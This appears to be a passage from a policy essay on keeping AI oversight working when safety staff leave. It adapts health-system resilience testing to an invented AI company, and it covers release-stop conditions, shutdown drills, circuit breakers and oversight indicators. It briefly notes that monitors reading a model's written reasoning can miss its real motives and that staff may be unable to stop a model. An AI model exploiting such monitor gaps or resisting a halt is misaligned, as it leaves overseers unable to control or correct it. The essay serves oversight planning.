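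It did this partly by borrowing expertise. Academics joined from Oxford and Cambridge, and the taskforce worked with outside groups including ARC Evals (now METR), so testing could begin before the government had hired a specialist in every subject. The taskforce also had £100 million, strong support from the prime minister and the appeal of a new project. A body rebuilding after political trouble may have none of these, so 11 months is closer to a best case than a typical one.

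OpenAI took about ten months to replace Joaquin Quiñonero Candela as head of Preparedness with Dylan Scandinaro, who arrived in February 2026. But it did not advertise the post until late December, at a salary of $555,000, and then filled it within about six weeks. For most of that time, other staff shared the work, and the company may not have been looking for a single leader. The delay therefore reflects OpenAI's priorities at least as much as a shortage of candidates. Scandinaro held the post for less than six months, until the reorganisation of July 2026.

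A post can also be filled before the lost capacity returns. When Johannes Heidecke left that month, OpenAI appointed an interim successor while it looked for a permanent one, The Next Web reported. An interim head can keep existing tests running but may find it harder to make long-term plans or oppose senior colleagues.

Fellowships can bring in candidates from outside the field and let an employer see how they work before hiring them. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers to do independent work on safety and alignment. But fellowships are a slow way to replace experienced evaluators. If AI testing takes even half as long to learn as foreign drug inspection, a fellow would need more than a year before working alone on the hardest cases. Fellows also take up the time of mentors, who are the people in shortest supply.

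### Does one team's recovery weaken another?

Rebuilding one team often takes experienced staff from another, at least at first, so one team can grow without the agency as a whole recovering. At the FDA, 61% of the investigators who left the main pool moved to other jobs in the agency. The specialist group that inspects foreign factories, which recruits experienced investigators from the main pool, grew from 10 people in November 2021 to 18 in June 2024. Over the same period, vacancies in the main pool rose from 20 to 37.

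AI companies and testing bodies recruit from one another in the same way. Scandinaro's move filled a post at OpenAI but left Anthropic with one fewer safety specialist. Lilian Weng, who ran OpenAI's safety systems before Heidecke, went to the start-up Thinking Machines. Several of the British institute's senior researchers came from AI companies. If every organisation fills its vacancies this way, each can report successful hiring while the total number of evaluators stays the same.

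Staff moves can still improve oversight overall. A second biosecurity expert adds less to a team than the first, so there would be a net gain if one moved from a well-staffed company to a testing body that had none. People also take methods with them, and a test that worked at one company may reveal a problem at another. Some of those who move would otherwise have left the field. But salaries tend to draw people to the richest companies, which do not necessarily have the weakest oversight.

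To judge whether the field is recovering, researchers would need to know how many people across all the main organisations can run each kind of test, and how many of them joined from outside those organisations. No public count of this kind exists. Without one, a hire from a rival safety team is evidence that one organisation has recovered, but it is little evidence about the others.

### Rebuilding trust

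Restoring authority takes less time than convincing people that it will last. The White House could issue a single instruction allowing the American testing centre to publish its findings again. But because officials had stopped its reports once before, AI companies and the public might wait to see whether the centre published a result that embarrassed an American company.

The same problem arises inside companies. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement agreements days after they became public in May 2024. Employees who then felt safer raising concerns may have reconsidered two years later, when the company fired three safety researchers. A company in this position could publish clearer rules on what staff may say to outside evaluators, but employees will probably judge those rules by what happens to the next person who relies on them.

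## How can oversight be tested before a crisis?

An organisation can find the weak points in its oversight before a crisis by describing a plausible one and asking the people who do the work what would fail. European health officials do this with a method called resilience testing, and an AI company could copy it with few changes.

### How resilience testing works

The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, a partnership hosted by WHO, developed the method with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. As Zimmermann, McKee and colleagues explain in *Strengthening Health Systems*, the idea came partly from stress tests in other sectors, such as banking. A test has four steps:

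1. The organisers choose a shock severe enough to push the system to breaking point.
2. They research how it would affect the system's main functions: governance, financing, staff and supplies, and the services themselves.
3. They bring together the people who run those functions and ask what would go wrong at each stage, from preparation to recovery.
4. The group identifies the worst weaknesses and possible remedies.

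The participants look for weaknesses, such as a gap in the law or a shortage of nurses, rather than trying to solve the crisis as they would in an ordinary simulation. Such weaknesses would matter in many crises, while a solution to one imaginary epidemic is of little use in the next real one.

WHO's *Building health system resilience to public health challenges* (2024) makes this kind of assessment one step in a longer process. Governments first make resilience a priority, then assess their existing capacity, plan and fund improvements, give permanent institutions responsibility for them, and review progress. WHO warns that spending more on health does not automatically produce resilience.

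### What Finland's test found

*Resilience testing in action* (Tynkkynen, 2025) describes a one-day trial of the method in Finland in April 2023. Organisers invited 27 experts, and 18 came. The scenario was an imaginary virus that mostly harmed children under seven and spread through adults without symptoms. Frightened parents, including nurses, would stay at home with their children just as the children's wards filled up. The scenario was close enough to COVID-19 for participants to draw on experience, but different enough that they couldn't simply repeat their earlier response.

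For each stage, participants thought alone for a few minutes, talked in small groups and then met as a full group. They also voted anonymously on the system's main strengths and weaknesses, which was useful because some people spoke much more than others in the full meeting.

Participants thought hospitals could double their capacity for pandemic patients for a limited time by cutting non-urgent care, and they expected the government to find money in the acute phase. They worried more about who would decide whose care to delay, and on what grounds. Without national rules, local officials would have to make these choices themselves and face the public anger alone.

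The test led its designers to improve the handbook, for example by limiting the exercise to one day. Tynkkynen does not document any change in Finnish policy. Tests were also held in Greece and the Spanish region of Asturias, where ISGlobal, a research institute, helped to test the health system against heat waves. *Evaluating health system resilience testing; what makes this practice successful?* (Zimmermann, Haywood and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials used the results to develop policy in two of the three places, but doesn't identify the two.

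In the three tests, 94% of participants found the exercise valuable, and 76% thought a different scenario would have revealed different strengths and weaknesses. The evaluators, some of whom had helped design the method, mainly asked for opinions. Their results show that experts find such a day useful, but not that it helps a health system in a real crisis.

### Deciding in advance what must continue

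Many governments also list the health services that must continue in an emergency. During COVID-19, WHO advised countries to agree on such a list and suggested including vaccination, maternity care, medicines for long-term illnesses and emergency treatment. Having a list addresses the Finnish participants' worry, because officials decide what to delay before anyone is angry or exhausted.

Each essential service needs people and money that managers can't easily take away, because putting a service on a list doesn't keep it going by itself. The American waiver of 2025, for example, couldn't sustain HIV testing without staff.

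OpenAI gave safety work a similar priority in August 2026, but only after the Hugging Face attack. A company that already had a list could have acted on it immediately.

### An invented company loses a third of its evaluators

Suppose a company has 12 evaluators and plans to release a model in six weeks, or 30 working days. Four of them resign, including two of its three biologists. The same week, a rival launches a competing model, and the head of product asks to keep the release date.

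The organisers of a resilience test would begin by listing the team's planned work. An evaluator-day is one person working for one day.

| Work | Evaluator-days | Can it wait until after the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement tests | 110 | No |
| Biological and chemical tests | 60 | No |
| Attempts to get round the model's safeguards | 50 | No |
| Help for outside testers | 30 | No |
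| Reviewing alerts from internal use | 30 | No, because this is daily work |
| System card | 30 | No, but a shorter card would save 10 days |
| Designing tests for future models | 50 | Yes |
| Total | 360 | |

The eight remaining evaluators can supply 240 evaluator-days in six weeks. Taking over their colleagues' work adds 20 evaluator-days to the workload, bringing it to 380. Postponing the design of new tests and shortening the system card reduces this to 320, which eight people can finish in eight weeks. On these figures, the release should be two weeks late.

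The biological tests cause a longer delay. If only a trained biologist can run them, the one who stayed needs 60 working days, or 12 weeks. The company would then wait six extra weeks instead of the two estimated from a simple headcount. If it had contracted an outside biologist who could start after two weeks, the two biologists would finish the tests in seven weeks. The outsider would also take on 25 days of the team's work, so everything would be ready about seven working days late.

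Work on designing new tests would probably stop first, since no release depends on it and no customer would notice. Help for outside testers might slip next, because an overworked evaluator can leave an outsider's question unanswered for a week without cancelling anything. The biological tests would stall more visibly. Alert reviews might appear to continue while tired staff spent less time on each one.

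Postponing the new tests is reasonable only if someone sets a date to resume them, because otherwise the next release will be a good reason to postpone them again.

The system card is harder to delay. California requires a public report with each new frontier model, so the company can shorten the card but not skip it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a company acting in good faith deliver its separate report to the EU's AI Office up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

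### What should stop the release, and who decides?

The participants should agree on the conditions for stopping a release before anyone wants to make an exception. For this company, they might be:

- evaluators have not finished a test for a capability that could cause mass harm;
- a test puts the model over a dangerous threshold and the required safeguards aren't ready;
- engineers have changed the model substantially since the tests;
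- staff can't reliably stop the model when they try.

The company can't use the rival's launch as a reason to skip tests, because it doesn't yet know what its own model can do. The head of product might argue, with some merit, that the launch should count too, because one more model with a dangerous capability may add less harm if customers can already get that capability elsewhere.

Companies differ on who has the final say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Anthropic's rule as of 2025, under which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy decide to go ahead and tell the board and an oversight trust before acting. The board hears in time to object, but its approval isn't required.

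The European Code describes a useful division of labour. One executive manages the risk and may also run research or products. A different executive monitors the risk and must not run either, and a board committee oversees both executives. The invented company could let the monitoring executive block the release and let only the board committee overrule that decision in writing. The company would also need to name a deputy in case the monitoring executive is among the people who leave.

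The Finnish test suggests some rules for running the exercise. Junior evaluators should be able to vote anonymously, because they may not want to contradict the head of product in front of colleagues. Zimmermann, Haywood and colleagues found that a test needs neutral facilitators and the support of the health ministry. At a company, an outside evaluator could provide the facilitator, and the chief executive would have to commit to considering the results.

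### Testing the off switch

Engineers should practise stopping a harmless training run as well as discussing the procedure, because discussion alone can't show whether a stop system works. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026 when staff needed it, and talking through the procedure might not have revealed the fault. Some of the practice should take place at night and when the usual people are on holiday.

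In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends setting up automatic "circuit breakers" in advance, like those that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the AI system disconnected. After a halt, the system should restart in a restricted "safe mode" until staff are confident they have dealt with the cause. Gruetzemacher also urges AI developers to write their own plans for loss-of-control incidents, including rules for reporting worrying behaviour.

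Gruetzemacher also proposes reducing the harm that an emergency shutdown would cause, so that leaders are more willing to order one. The paper is mainly about shutting down power and communications networks, but the same reasoning applies inside a company. If engineers save a training run every hour, stopping it loses at most an hour of work, and a nervous junior employee is more likely to stop it. These proposals are untested, but frequent saving and regular drills are easy enough to try anyway.

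### Six indicators for AI oversight

An exercise tests oversight on a single day. Figures collected regularly, such as the six below, can show whether oversight is weakening between exercises and provide a baseline for measuring the effect of a shock.

| Indicator | What it misses | How a company could game it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working days of evaluation per release | The number of evaluators and the quality of the tests | Start the clock with an early, weaker version | No regular series is known |
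| Days of outside access before release | How much outsiders could see and do | Offer a long period with a heavily restricted version | Sometimes, for individual models |
| Share of training runs monitored | Whether anyone acts on the alerts | Count many small runs and leave out a few large ones | OpenAI has described its coverage, but no regular figure is known |
| Delay of the system card | Whether the card is informative | Publish a thin card on time, or call the launch a "preview" | Outsiders can work it out from public dates |
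| Vacancies in key safety posts | The experience of the people in post | Abolish the post or appoint a temporary head indefinitely | Rarely; outsiders mostly rely on news reports |
| Time to halt a run | The time it takes to notice a problem and decide | Report only drills that staff knew about | OpenAI has published a 35-second figure and the timeline of one real failure |

The European Code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of tests and that outside evaluators should also get adequate time. In 2025, outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of that. Companies that follow the Code must tell the AI Office in their reports what access and resources they gave evaluators, so regulators may be able to compile figures that the public can't.

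Outsiders have started collecting some of this information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares outside testing at eight American and Chinese companies with the Code's requirements.

A company's monitoring coverage depends heavily on whether it counts runs or computing power. If it monitors 95 small runs but not five large ones that use 80% of its computing power, it covers 95% of its runs but only 20% of its computing power. Computing power is the better measure because the largest runs usually produce the most capable models. Even full coverage has limits when monitors rely on a model's written reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a warning from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's motives accurately.

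Some of the indicators are harder to game when used together. A company that shortens its tests to publish the system card on time would improve one figure and worsen another. Adding the share of planted problems that evaluators catch would provide a check on quality, which none of the six indicators measures directly.

### Why a short list is hard to agree on

Health researchers have found it easier to suggest indicators than to choose among them. For *Learning From Countries on Measuring and Defining Community-Based Resilience in Health Systems*, Rawat, Hsu and colleagues interviewed 486 people in Liberia, Sierra Leone, Nepal and Ethiopia in 2016, during or soon after Ebola, an earthquake and a drought. The participants suggested 193 indicators for community health care, compared with 64 in WHO's set for whole health systems.

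Some of the suggested measures concerned preparation, such as whether a district had an emergency plan. Others concerned the response, such as how long services took to resume, or the harm itself, such as the number of amputations after an earthquake. A severe earthquake can cause many amputations even in a well-prepared country, so that number reflects the severity of the earthquake as much as the quality of the health system.

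Participants also disagreed about whether a resilient health system was the same as a strong one or something more. Rawat and colleagues wanted to hear from communities, and 78% of the participants were community members or local health workers. But few community members had heard the word "resilience", so most of the material on defining and measuring it came from officials and aid organisations.

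A similar disagreement seems likely over AI. Evaluators would probably want to count testing time and access, lawyers would count missed deadlines, and the public might care most about accidents. Agreeing on a short list of measures for each decision may be more practical. For example, a board deciding whether to release a model needs to know which tests are unfinished, while a regulator checking for long-term decline needs the same few figures every quarter.

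Adding indicators also takes time from the people doing the work. The six above are only a starting point, and there is no evidence yet that they predict how a company will cope with a crisis. They might predict little, as the preparedness scores for health systems did, so researchers should check them against what happens in the next few crises.

### Can exercises become a ritual?

One of the 193 indicators was how often the lowest levels of the health system hold disaster drills. A manager could improve that number every year without fixing anything. People can also learn to perform well in a familiar exercise, or use a good result to reassure the public.

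A stress-test guide from ENISA (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, partly addresses this problem by making follow-up on the gaps a separate fifth step. At the invented company, someone would have to find a second biologist by a set date, and the organisers would then repeat that part of the test. Changing the scenario would also help, since a new one would probably expose different weaknesses.

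Follow-up is also the part people are most likely to neglect. The Finnish participants complained that recovery and learning got little attention on the day, just as in their normal work. A company could publish how many gaps remain open after six months, which would reveal less to attackers than describing the gaps.

A one-day exercise for all 12 evaluators uses 12 of the 360 evaluator-days, or about 3%, plus the organisers' preparation. Fixing the problems it reveals can take far more work, so a company that is happy to hold the exercise may still be reluctant to act on the results.

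### The cost of spare staff

The most expensive fix is to employ more evaluators than the company normally needs. To have 12 left after losing a third, it must start with 18, or 50% more. If each costs $500,000 a year, the extra six would cost $3 million a year. That is 0.6% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which California's main duties begin. Most frontier developers could probably afford this, but they might struggle to find six more qualified people.

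Spare staff are an obvious thing to cut when a company needs to save money, because they look wasteful if they are never needed, and even when they prevent a lapse, there may be no visible event to show it. Public health has a similar problem. WHO notes that most of the limited public money for health goes to treating illness rather than preventing it, and cites an OECD recommendation to invest 1.4% of GDP a year in making health systems resilient.

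The company could protect its reserve staff by giving them useful work that can stop in an emergency, such as designing new tests. But if every release becomes an emergency, they will never get to that work. The company could instead train engineers from other teams to run established evaluations for a few weeks a year. These engineers would already have full-time jobs, so dismissing them would save money only if the company no longer needed their main work.

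Some of these part-time evaluators would come from teams that want the release to go ahead, so they shouldn't judge the results of their own products. They also couldn't replace the most specialised staff. The Finnish participants had the same worry about hospitals, where a high proportion of specialists can make it harder to move people to unfamiliar work in a crisis.

Contracts with outside evaluators would cost less than employing permanent specialists, but several companies might need the same few people at once, because a rival's launch can set off a rush of releases across the industry. The company should therefore ask the evaluators how many other clients they have promised to help.

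Time is the other kind of reserve. If the company had scheduled two spare weeks before its release, it could have absorbed the general loss of staff without extra evaluators, though not the loss of its biologists. Spare weeks don't require scarce experts, but the head of product can remove them from the schedule on the day a rival launches, unless the board committee has to agree.
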